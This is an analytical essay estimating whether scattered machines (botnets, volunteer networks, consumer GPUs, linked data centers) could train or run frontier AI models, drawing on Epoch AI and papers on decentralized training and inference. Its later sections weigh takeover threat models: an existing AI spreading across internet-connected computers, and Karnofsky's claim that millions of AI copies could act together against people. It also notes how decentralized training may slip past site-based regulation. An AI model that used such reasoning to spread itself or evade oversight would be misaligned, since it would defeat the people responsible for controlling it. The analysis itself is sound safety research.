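A botnet of a million computers, each with four processor cores and no separate graphics chip, would reach 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 0.0127 teraFLOP/s per core, or about 50 H100s. Clemmensen's 100 million computers would equal about 5,000 H100s. The assumed speed is low for a modern processor. Zimmerman and colleagues give 0.046 teraFLOP/s per core for an Intel chip from 2013, which would raise the 5,000 to about 18,000. Cores ten times as fast as assumed would bring the total to about 50,000. That is a lot of computing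 power, but a single large AI data center has several times as much.

Gaming computers can supply far more computing power than ordinary ones. One RTX 4090 does as much arithmetic as about 1,600 of those four-core machines at the cautious speed, and a million RTX 4090s would equal 83,000 H100s. It takes about 200 of the older GTX 980s to equal one H100, so an estimate based on the number of gaming computers in the world would be wrong by a large factor unless it accounted for the age of the chips. Matching 300,000 H100s would take 3.6 million RTX 4090s or 60 million GTX 980s, all running at once.

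### What money has gathered for Bitcoin

Volunteers lend computers that they already own. If a network pays well enough, people will also buy machines for it, as many have for Bitcoin. The computers that maintain Bitcoin's records, called miners, put trial numbers through a fixed formula, the hash function, until one of them gets a result below a set target. That computer's owner receives new coins. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so an owner with more machines wins more often.

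Epoch AI used a reading of 943 exahashes a second for the whole network, or 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses a second. It took the cost of equipment from figures that IREN, a mining company, gave to investors in November 2024:

- Mining chips for one exahash a second: $18.9 million
- Power supply and buildings for the 15 megawatts they use: about $11.3 million
- Total: about $30 million

Multiplying the total by 943 gives $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. This is the cost of building an equivalent network at IREN's prices, and miners may have spent more or less on the equipment they own. The estimate dates from the end of 2025. At the same prices, each additional 100 exahashes a second would add about $3 billion.

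The mining chips cannot train an AI. Their circuits are built to calculate one hash function, and no software can make them multiply the large tables of numbers in a neural network. Epoch AI uses Bitcoin to estimate how much money a decentralized network might attract, and $30 billion would pay for an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt. Epoch estimates that such a site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4's training run used.

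A network for training AI would have trouble raising that much. Bitcoin pays miners in coins that they can sell at once, while the owners of an AI model have nothing to sell until it is trained, and may have nothing to sell even then. Mining is also less scattered than many people assume, since companies such as IREN run their machines in large, purpose-built sites. These sites have the power connections that AI companies need, and a miner could keep the connection while replacing the chips. If the whole Bitcoin network were as efficient as IREN's machines, it would draw about 14 gigawatts.

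### The stock of AI chips

Data centers hold a far larger pool. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts the number sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. It estimates that about 16 million of these were running if companies take three months to install new chips, or 12 million if they take six. The stock had tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to double or triple again in 2026. At that pace, total sales would have reached 34 to 46 million H100-equivalents by early October 2026.

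No single site has more than a small part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's December article estimated that the largest data centers, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, less than 2% of the world's stock. In May it estimated about 500,000 for the Amazon campus in Indiana where Anthropic rents chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest data center in operation. xAI was aiming for 1.4 million H100-equivalents there. If a decentralized project could borrow just 1% of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, it could do 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization, almost as much as training Grok 4 took.

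This pool of chips is the only one here that could clearly support training on today's largest scale, but a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% is mostly in other companies' data centers, since Epoch AI's figures leave out ordinary home computers. The chips are spread across many buildings, but anyone who wanted to pool them would have to deal with companies that know what they are worth.

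Epoch AI suggested in December that a significant fraction of chips might stand idle for long periods, but didn't estimate how much. By May it was reporting that supply was tight and hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30%, which makes this less likely. When xAI decided to give up Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, it rented the entire site to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A project that relies on spare chips has to compete for them with customers like Anthropic.

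### Whether the scattered runs can catch up

Several companies already train models on machines joined by ordinary internet links. According to Epoch AI's December article, the computation in the largest of these runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier runs, the largest anywhere, have recently grown about 5-fold a year, so the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. If frontier runs are 1,000 times larger, closing the gap at these rates would take about five years, because 4⁵ is about 1,000. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would be mid-2031.

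The 20-fold rate partly reflects a very low starting point. The largest decentralized runs that Epoch AI lists used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing the higher figure by 600,000 gives 10¹⁸ FLOP for 2020, which one H100 could do in about 17 minutes. A project that small can grow 20-fold by adding a few machines. Another 20-fold increase from 6 × 10²³ FLOP would require about as much computation as Folding@home's entire network could have supplied in two months at its highest published speed.

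Epoch AI used Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate how much decentralized networks could grow. It concluded that they could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation. From this, it expected the current growth to last three to six years, which seems too long. Decentralized training runs are growing 20-fold a year, so a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Three to six years fits a rate of 4-fold a year, which is how fast the gap is closing. If the runs keep growing 20-fold a year, the decentralized projects would use up their room for growth well before 2031.

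They may have even less room to grow than that. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, achieved an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than Folding@home's highest published speed would yield at 30% utilization. To grow much further, Templar would need to attract and keep more computing power than the largest volunteer project ever did. The largest data centers were about 300 times faster than Templar. Even a Bitcoin-sized investment would reach the frontier only temporarily, since frontier training runs growing 5-fold a year would pass 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a little over a year after Grok 4.

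Epoch AI doubts that the gap will close this decade, mainly because it doesn't expect decentralized developers to obtain enough chips. It thinks slow connections will not limit the size of decentralized training runs anytime soon. But companies rich enough to buy frontier amounts of computing power can build their own data centers, which are more efficient, so they have little reason to train over the internet. That leaves decentralized training to smaller companies. Decentralized methods also lose some performance, so a decentralized run would have to be larger than a centralized one to produce an equally good model.

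## Whether scattered machines can train one large model

People on the Extropians list doubted that scattered computers could work together on an AI well before Bradbury's warning. In August 1999, Spike Jones, a member, suggested linking members' home computers and running them day and night to bring the singularity closer. Hal Finney (1999) replied in *Re: singularity and exi-GIMPS team* that the idea was interesting, but programmers had always struggled to adapt software to loosely connected machines. He wrote that perhaps a shortage of computing power was holding back AI, but somebody still had to find a problem that such a network could solve despite the slow communication between its machines.

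Finney cited Network Tierra as a cautionary tale. In the mid-1990s Thomas Ray got a lot of publicity for Tierra, a simulation in which small programs evolved into parasites and predators. He then tried to extend it over many personal computers, so that the programs could migrate between machines with different amounts of memory and running time. By Finney's account, the project got bogged down in bugs, and its web page had not changed for a year. This is better evidence that such software is hard to write than that connections were too slow, because small programs that migrate now and then need little bandwidth.

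In December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: Blue Gene* that he had given up on running an AI distributed over the internet. He expected to need massive supercomputers instead and hoped that their owners would rent them out. He gave no reasons for the change. His later scenario of an AI "eating the Internet" concerned a program that already worked, so it does not address whether scattered machines could train one.

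### Five thousand years on a home connection

Epoch AI calculated how long training would take over home internet connections using the usual method, data parallelism. In this method, each node (a machine or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and exchanges its corrections with the others after every batch. The calculation was for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

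- Number of exchanges: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000
- Data per exchange: 671 billion corrections × 32 bits × 2, for sending and receiving ≈ 43 trillion bits
- Time per exchange at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed: about 8.3 days
- Time for all exchanges: about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000

The calculation leaves out the time training spends on computation, so faster chips would not shorten the estimated time. If the nodes could spend no more than ten minutes on each exchange, the largest model they could train this way would have about 600 million parameters.

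Slow connections also hold back the training of small models. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training an 800-million-parameter model on several chips that divided long texts between them. Training ran more than 20 times slower over links of 300 megabits a second than over links of 100 gigabits a second. Over the slower links, the chips would have needed more than 150 days to process 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

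### Exchanging corrections less often

The biggest single saving comes from letting each node work alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that repeats the following round:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for many steps, up to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference combines everything it learned in those steps.
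4. The nodes average their differences and use the average to update the shared model. This outer update usually has momentum, meaning that it also continues partly in the direction of earlier updates.

With 500 steps per round, the DeepSeek-sized run would need 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the transfers would take about 11 years instead of 5,300.

The result differs slightly from that of ordinary training because the copies drift apart while they work on different data, and an average of several good models may be worse than one model that learned from all the data together. Douillard and colleagues found that eight workers matched fully synchronous training on a standard collection of web text while communicating 500 times less. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) examined the method across many model sizes. Epoch AI, however, concludes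 from that paper that going from one node to eight lowers performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

If each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by 1.5, then 10,000 nodes need about six times as much computation as a data center to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. Extending it to 280,000 nodes, the number of graphics chips in Folding@home's cautious count, gives a factor of nearly 12. That many RTX 4090s could do 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization, but the model would be only as good as one trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data center. The rule is very uncertain at that scale because the training runs described below had at most about a hundred machines computing at once.

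*SPICE* (2026) introduces a method in which each node exchanges parameters directly with some of the others, sending fewer parameters to each but reaching more nodes. When bandwidth was tight, this trained better models than sending more parameters to fewer nodes, and quality fell less as the number of copies of the model grew.

### Sending fewer bits

The nodes can also make each exchange smaller. One way is quantization, or rounding each correction to fewer bits. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run by the company Prime Intellect, used 8 bits instead of 32, which cut the traffic to a quarter. At 4 bits, the 11 years of transfers in the DeepSeek-sized example would shrink to 16 months.

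Another is sparsification, in which a node sends only its largest corrections. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods to train a model of 72 billion parameters. Their software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest corrections in each block. Each correction takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many.

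Throwing the other 4,032 changes away would slowly damage the model, because many small changes in one direction can add up to something important. Each node therefore keeps a record of what it has not yet sent, a technique called error feedback:

- Sent = rounded(largest entries of (0.95 × backlog + new change))
- New backlog = 0.95 × backlog + new change − sent

Suppose training would move one parameter by 0.01 in every round, but only changes above 0.04 make it into the top 64. The node sends nothing for that parameter for four rounds, while the backlog grows to about 0.037. In the fifth round the total reaches 0.045 and the node sends it, so the change arrives late and slightly reduced instead of being lost.

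Nodes can also spend less time idle by computing while they communicate. In INTELLECT-1, each node trained independently for about 38 minutes, then sat idle for about 7 while the nodes exchanged corrections. A later version of DiLoCo avoids most of this waiting by synchronizing one portion of the parameters at a time while training continues. Combined with 4-bit rounding, this method needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

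Epoch AI estimated how much larger these methods could make a run like INTELLECT-1 over the same connections. Four-bit rounding and sending only a quarter of the corrections would allow a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the run would use 64 times as much computation. Sending data while the machines compute could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation. Starting from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP, this comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or about 3% of the computation used to train Grok 4. The estimate assumes that combining the methods doesn't reduce their savings, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tested many of them at scale or together.

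### Splitting the model between machines

All these methods require each node to hold the whole model. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take more than 1,300 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Owners of single graphics cards can help train a model this large only if the network splits it across nodes.

A neural network works in layers, and the usual way to split one across machines is to give each machine a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first machine processes some text and passes its intermediate results, the activations, to the machine with the next stage. After the last stage, the corrections travel back along the same route. The machines must communicate for every piece of text, but Epoch AI describes how larger models ease this problem, through what the developers of a method called SWARM named the square-cube law. Doubling the width of the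 network doubles the activations a machine must send but quadruples its arithmetic, so a larger model gives each machine more work per bit it sends. Leitl's cubes of artificial neurons had the same advantage.

Even so, the traffic is too heavy for a home connection without compression. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Each of the model's activations has 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits for a text of 4,096 tokens. Sending that uncompressed at 200 megabits a second takes 3.4 seconds, while a typical machine in the middle of the network needed less than 0.3 seconds for its arithmetic.

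Pluralis made the activations a hundred times smaller by restricting what each layer can output. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token. Pluralis-8B's layers can add only combinations of about 51 fixed patterns, so a machine can send 51 coefficients per token instead of 5,120 numbers. The receiving machine has a copy of the patterns and rebuilds the list exactly. In the paper's notation, each output matrix W becomes Z × Uᵀ, where U holds the fixed patterns and training changes only Z. The transfer now takes about 0.03 seconds.

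This compression loses no information in transit, but it limits what the model's layers can express. In a test with about a billion parameters, models with this limit learned as quickly as a centralized reference run. The test lasted about 10,000 steps, a tenth of the planned schedule.

Several machines hold copies of the same stage, and these copies also drift apart. Pluralis had the machines average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. The machines kept training while the averaging ran in the background, so replacing a parameter with the average would have erased the training done in the meantime. Instead, each machine took the difference between the average and the value it had sent, and added that to its current value. For example, if a machine sent 1.00 and the average came back as 1.04, but local training had meanwhile moved the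 parameter to 1.02, the machine added 0.04 to 1.02 and got 1.06.

Small inconsistencies matter in such a system. Machines recompute part of their work during the backward pass, and Avraham and colleagues tested having a different copy of the stage do this. After 8,000 steps, the model's loss was about 0.4 higher than when the same machine handled both the forward and backward passes, which is a large gap for a language model.

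### Improving a model that already exists

Some kinds of training need much less communication between machines. One is reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use to improve a finished language model. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Separate machines can make the attempts without communicating with each other. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is tens of kilobytes of text, while a full set of corrections for a large model is many gigabytes.

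Generating the attempts also takes most of the chips' time. It requires fewer operations than calculating the corrections, but the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, which is slow.

The machines need fresh copies of the model as it improves. A model of 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, and downloading it at 500 megabits a second takes 17 minutes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating text while the new copy downloads, using a version that is often two to five updates old.

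Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, an existing model of that size. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes generated attempts, using four times as much computing power as the nodes that updated the parameters. The trainer discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, since they gave no indication of what to change. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) lists 18 contributors of computing power in its acknowledgments, far fewer than the number of nodes. Prime Intellect went back to a centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, the model's larger successor.

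Further training on new text is also easier to spread across machines than training from scratch. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a system in which one set of machines trains continuously on compressed signals while a slower set supplies accurate corrections in the background. It matched uncompressed training while running over 40 times faster on slow links. These results are more relevant to Bradbury's fear than results on training from scratch, because he assumed that someone had already written the AI.

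### Three models trained over the internet

Three runs that trained a model from the beginning give the best evidence of what the methods achieve together:

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | December 2024 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Computation, in FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
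| Participants at one time | Up to 14 nodes | Up to 20 | About 60, plus 44 company machines |
| Chips | 8 H100s per node | At least 8 B200s each | Mostly one consumer card each |
| Time spent computing | 83–96% | 94.5% | 54% |
| Share of peak speed | 36–41% | About 22% | 24% |

The figure for Covenant-72B's computation is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest training run of its kind, but Grok 4's training used about 1,000 times as much computation. The last two rows differ because a chip can be busy and still run far below its peak speed.

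*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these runs. Thirty companies and other providers lent machines on three continents, joining and leaving during the run. The chips ran at a share of their peak speed within Epoch AI's normal range for data centers, because each node was a server whose eight chips had fast links to one another. Epoch AI estimated from test results that the finished model's general ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from about the same time that used a similar amount of computation.

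Covenant-72B's settings imply a training speed of 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, since an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round and each processed 11.8 million tokens in about 21 minutes. That speed is 22% of the peak of 135 B200 chips, and only about a thirteenth of the speed Epoch AI gave for Templar, the network that carried out the run. If the lower figure is right, Templar supplied much less computing power than Folding@home could have in 2020.

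The reported communication time is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds per round on connections that send at 110 megabits a second and receive at 500. One participant's compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to send at that speed, and receiving the updates of 19 others would take ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than stated or the limits applied to each chip separately. This weakens the claim that ordinary internet links were enough for a model of this size.

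The finished model did well for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing gets 25%, the scores were:

- Covenant-72B: 67.1%
- Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens: 65.6%
- K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion parameters: 65.5%
- INTELLECT-1: 32.7%
- Consilience, a decentralized model with 40 billion parameters: 24.2%

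It was weaker on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, scoring 80.6% against 84.3% for Llama 2 70B. After further training to follow instructions, it solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the chat version of K2 solved 79.0%.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of decentralization on quality, because the models learned from different text. Developers have become better at selecting training data since Llama 2 was released in 2023, and this could hide a loss in quality from the slow connections. The scores do rule out a collapse in quality at this scale.

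Avraham and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for Pluralis-8B by training a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same data, compression and sparse averaging. They ran it for 27,000 steps, over which its loss was slightly lower than the scattered run's. This comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from compression, which both runs used. The scattered run also processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of peak capacity, 63% of what a conventional cluster of H100s processed with a model of similar size. Avraham and colleagues report no benchmark scores.

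### Whose machines these were

None of the three runs used the spare time of ordinary home computers. Participants in Covenant-72B were scattered, but each needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's data-center chips.

Pluralis-8B came closest to the original idea. Of its 330 outside machines, 55% had gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center chip. To join, a machine needed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a download speed of 200 megabits a second and a short delay to the other machines. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, so many of the consumer cards were evidently in servers. Devices in volunteer projects averaged 11.4 gigabytes when Anderson described them.

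Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Its machines ran the whole first and last stages and did all the averaging, and four of them supported each of the five stages in between. The 24 machines at the two ends provided 30% of the pool's peak speed. If the 20 in the middle stages were the same type, the company provided about 56% in total. The entire pool had the peak speed of about 40 H100s.

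Pluralis received requests to join from 612 computers or networks, admitted 208, and allowed only about 60 outside machines at a time. Each additional copy of a stage makes averaging slower and more likely to fail, which gave Pluralis reason to limit the number. When one stage near the end of the network became a bottleneck, the engineers decided against adding machines to it because they thought the copies would drift apart and cancel the gain in speed. They expect larger models to need less communication relative to their arithmetic, but that alone would not raise the number of copies that can work together.

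### Faulty and dishonest participants

During the 40 days of the Pluralis-8B run, outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Ordinary training software stops when one machine disconnects, but Pluralis's software sends the work to another copy of the same stage, and it gives faster machines more work. A new machine receives averaged parameters for 400 steps, then trains on real data for 100 more before its results count. Any machine that fails in two of three consecutive averaging rounds shuts itself down.

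Avraham and colleagues also deliberately caused failures while training a smaller model. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each averaging round, and it recovered once the faulty machines were gone. A pool of home computers whose owners switch them off every evening would have trouble staying above that level.

Dishonesty is harder to deal with. Comparing two computers' answers, as volunteer projects do, would not work well here, because honest machines with slightly different copies of a model will produce different updates. Covenant-72B relied on a scoring system called Gauntlet. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve on a small sample of text. It does this both for text the participant was supposed to train on and for other text. If the update helps more with the other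 text, the participant probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. The software also scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

About 24 participants sent updates in a typical round, and the system used about 17 of them. It capped the number it would use at 20, so some of the participants it left out may have been honest. Participants had a reason to cheat because a blockchain, a shared public ledger, paid them for useful contributions. This kind of scoring catches laziness and sabotage better than subtle manipulation, because an update could improve predictions on the sample and still train hidden bad behavior into the model.

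Pluralis checked that each joining machine ran an unmodified copy of its software, then gave the machine a digital credential that the other machines could verify. The company could bar an owner by refusing to renew the credential. This system is effective, but it depends on a central gatekeeper.

A participant might also steal the model. Nobody in the Pluralis-8B network needed to hold more than one stage, but an attacker could leave, rejoin under a new identity and collect the stages one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that neighboring stages regularly scramble their parameters in ways that cancel out. The complete network still works, but stages copied at different times no longer fit together. On models of about a billion parameters or fewer, repairing a stolen set took at least 60% as much training text as training a new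 model. The protection is intended to let contributors charge for using the model and recover their costs. If it works, it would ease the shortage of money that makes large decentralized runs unlikely.

### Linked data centers and rules about large sites

The same research is useful to companies that own several data centers. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) distinguishes decentralization within one organization, such as Meta's training of Llama 3, from community-run projects such as INTELLECT-1. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens using 16,000 H100s. By the usual rule, training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 600 times INTELLECT-1's total.

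Large companies are now building data centers of a gigawatt or more and linking them with their own fiber-optic cables. According to Epoch AI, a company that can't get 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place could divide a training run between ten such sites. Most of the difficulties described above would then disappear, because the sites are few, the owner trusts all of them, and none will drop out over the price of electricity. The exchange that takes 8.3 days on a home connection would take 43 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. Training across distant sites is therefore likely to reach the frontier first inside a few rich companies, rather than on people's idle PCs.

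Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find large training runs by watching a small number of big sites. This largely holds for linked data centers, which are still enormous and belong to known companies. But training over the internet limits how small a model such rules can cover, as Epoch AI points out. Training Covenant-72B took only about 20 groups of chips at a time, each small enough to pass for an ordinary business customer's. For now, models trained this way use about a thousandth of the computation of the largest, and the projects have had identifiable organizers whom a government could order to stop. Pluralis intends to remove the need for a central organizer. If it succeeds, regulators who want to cover models of this size would need another approach, such as rules about how people distribute or use them.

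## What extra computers would give an AI that already exists

Bradbury assumed that the AI already exists. More machines could let such an AI run in more copies, reason faster or for longer before it answers, or train further. Slow connections would hamper further training, as they hamper all training over the internet. More copies and longer reasoning need only inference, so ordinary computers are more likely to be useful for them.

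### How many copies would fit

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because anyone can download its parameters. Mistral (2026), the French company that trained it, lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and each step uses 4 of its 128 "experts", or specialized parts of the network, plus one that every token shares, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

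At 2 FLOP per active parameter, one token takes 1.04 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A stream, meaning one text that the model is generating, therefore needs 5.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens a second. Chips generate text well below their rated speed, so this estimate assumes that a network delivers a tenth of it. Folding@home would then serve about 47,000 streams based on its highest published speed, or about 10,000 based on its cautious native speed.

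Memory is the tighter limit. At 4 bits each, 1.05 trillion parameters should take 525 gigabytes, but the actual file is about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier in *Mistral Large 4*. Holding it takes 26 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If all 280,000 graphics chips at Folding@home's peak had come with that much memory, the network could have held just under 11,000 copies. Most gaming cards in 2020 had much less memory. With 8 gigabytes per card, each copy would have needed 77 cards, and the network could have held about 3,600 copies.

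Rounding the parameters more harshly, to roughly 1 bit each, reduces the size of a copy to 233 gigabytes. Each copy then needs ten of the larger cards, which raises the total to 28,000 copies. But Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much this lowers quality.

One copy can serve several streams, because a chip can read a parameter from memory once and use it for several texts. Spreading 47,000 streams over 11,000 copies would mean four or five each. A mixture-of-experts model saves less when the streams are few, since different texts usually use different experts and the chip has to read them all. Each stream also takes up memory, because the model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 9.6 gigabytes for a single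 text of 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3. Newer designs store less per token, but Mistral Large 4 accepts texts of up to a million tokens, and 26 cards have only 14 gigabytes left once they hold the parameters.

Reading from memory also limits how fast one stream can generate tokens. The active parameters take up about 26 gigabytes at 4 bits, and an RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second. If each card holds a few layers, the cards work one after another, so reading the parameters takes about 26 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes little more than one. Even with instant connections, adding more cards could not push a stream past about 38 tokens a second.

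### The delay between machines

Data sent between homes arrives after a noticeable delay, and generating a text incurs that delay more often than training on one. In training, all the tokens pass through the layers together, while in generation each token has to go through the whole model before work on the next can begin. For a text of t tokens and a model split into n parts, Borzunov and colleagues count about n rounds of communication in training and n × t in generation.

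Each round carries little data, about 24 kilobytes for a model the size of GPT-3, so a home connection has enough bandwidth for a single stream. But the delay between machines makes the stream slow. If Mistral Large 4 ran on 26 machines that were 10 milliseconds apart, each token would spend 260 milliseconds in transit, and the stream would produce 3.5 tokens a second. At 50 milliseconds apart, it would produce less than one token a second.

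Measured speeds are in the same range. Petals is a system that lets volunteers each hold some of a model's layers and pass the results along. It ran BLOOM, a model of 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics chips at about one token a second (*Petals*, 2022). According to the project, it runs Llama 2 70B at up to 6 tokens a second. This is slow, but using a single graphics card that is too small for the model was slower, because the card has to fetch layers from the computer's main memory as it needs them. Borzunov and colleagues calculated that this takes at least 11 seconds per token for a model of 175 billion parameters, because 350 gigabytes have to cross a link that carries 31.5 gigabytes a second.

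Petals also keeps working when owners switch off their machines. Each machine stores its intermediate results for a text, and the user's computer keeps a record of everything it sent to that machine. If that machine goes offline, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the record. The replacement uses this to rebuild the lost results, so only the missing part of the work has to be repeated.

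In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three RTX 5090 cards, first in one data center and then spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, processing 32 texts at once. Sending intermediate results between the cards took 10 milliseconds in the data center and 58 milliseconds across the three states, where it made up more than half of the total time.

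Chen and colleagues' own system, BloomBee, compresses the data and lets each chip start on the next group of texts while the last group is in transit. With chips in California, New Jersey and Canada, it reached 108 tokens a second, against 89 for Petals. BloomBee was generating 32 texts at once, so each grew by about 3.4 tokens a second. Chen and colleagues intend it for jobs where nobody is waiting for an answer, such as processing large sets of documents.

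Engineers can reduce the number of rounds by having a small, quick model draft several tokens ahead and the large model check the draft in one pass. In BloomBee, this raised the total speed from 104 to 117 tokens a second on data-center links. On links of 250 megabits a second, it lowered the speed from 95 to 75 tokens a second, because sending the extra drafts took more time than the reduction in rounds saved.

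A more radical approach is to refine a whole passage in a single trip through the model's layers instead of generating one token at a time. Toth and Oprisa (2026) describe a model that does this in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. On three distant machines, ordinary generation produced 2.8 tokens a second, and their method produced more than 300 with some models. These were timing tests on models with random parameters, so the output was meaningless. The models they did train were small and predicted text one character at a time, slightly less well than a conventional network. Nobody has yet shown that larger models of this kind can write as well as ordinary ones. If they can, most of the delay described here will disappear.

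Until then, the best use of scattered machines is to split each copy across as few of them as possible. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a scheduler on this principle for seven gaming cards in separate data centers. They found that with each further split, the added communication slows the model much more than the added computing speeds it up, while each further copy lets the network handle more requests. A model of 30 billion parameters at 4 bits takes 15 gigabytes and fits on one 24-gigabyte card, so 280,000 such cards could run 280,000 copies without any delay between machines, though each copy would be less capable than a model too large for one card.

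The delay matters most for long reasoning. Recent models often do better on hard problems when they write out many steps before answering. A chain of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second and more than nine hours at 3. A pool of home computers can run thousands of these chains at once, but an opponent with a data center would finish a chain of the same length sooner.

### Several hundred million copies

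Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument that copies alone would make an AI powerful, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He set aside the idea of an AI much cleverer than people and asked what would happen if AIs were merely as able as a skilled person working remotely. He took two figures from the optimistic end of Cotra's estimates:

- Computation to train the first such AI: 10³⁰ FLOP
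- Speed needed to run it: 10¹⁴ FLOP/s
- Running time that the training computation would buy: 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky saw this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He argued that if such a population worked together against people, it would threaten civilization even if none of its members were a genius.

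The number of copies depends on the ratio of the compute used in training to the compute needed to run one copy for a year. Byrnes expects a ratio of about 20 for a brain-like AI, so its makers could run about 20 copies for a year. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 could run about 3 million streams of Mistral Large 4 for a year at 50 tokens a second. That is a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, but it would still be a very large workforce if each stream could do a person's work.

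Limited memory lowers the estimate again. About 40,000 H100s could do Grok 4's training run in a year at 40% utilization. Their combined memory is 3.2 million gigabytes, enough for 5,200 copies of Mistral Large 4. Each copy would have to serve nearly 600 streams, with no memory left for the texts being processed. Karnofsky's estimate doesn't account for memory, and neither did Grace's count of the minds that the world's computers could run.

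### What many copies can do together

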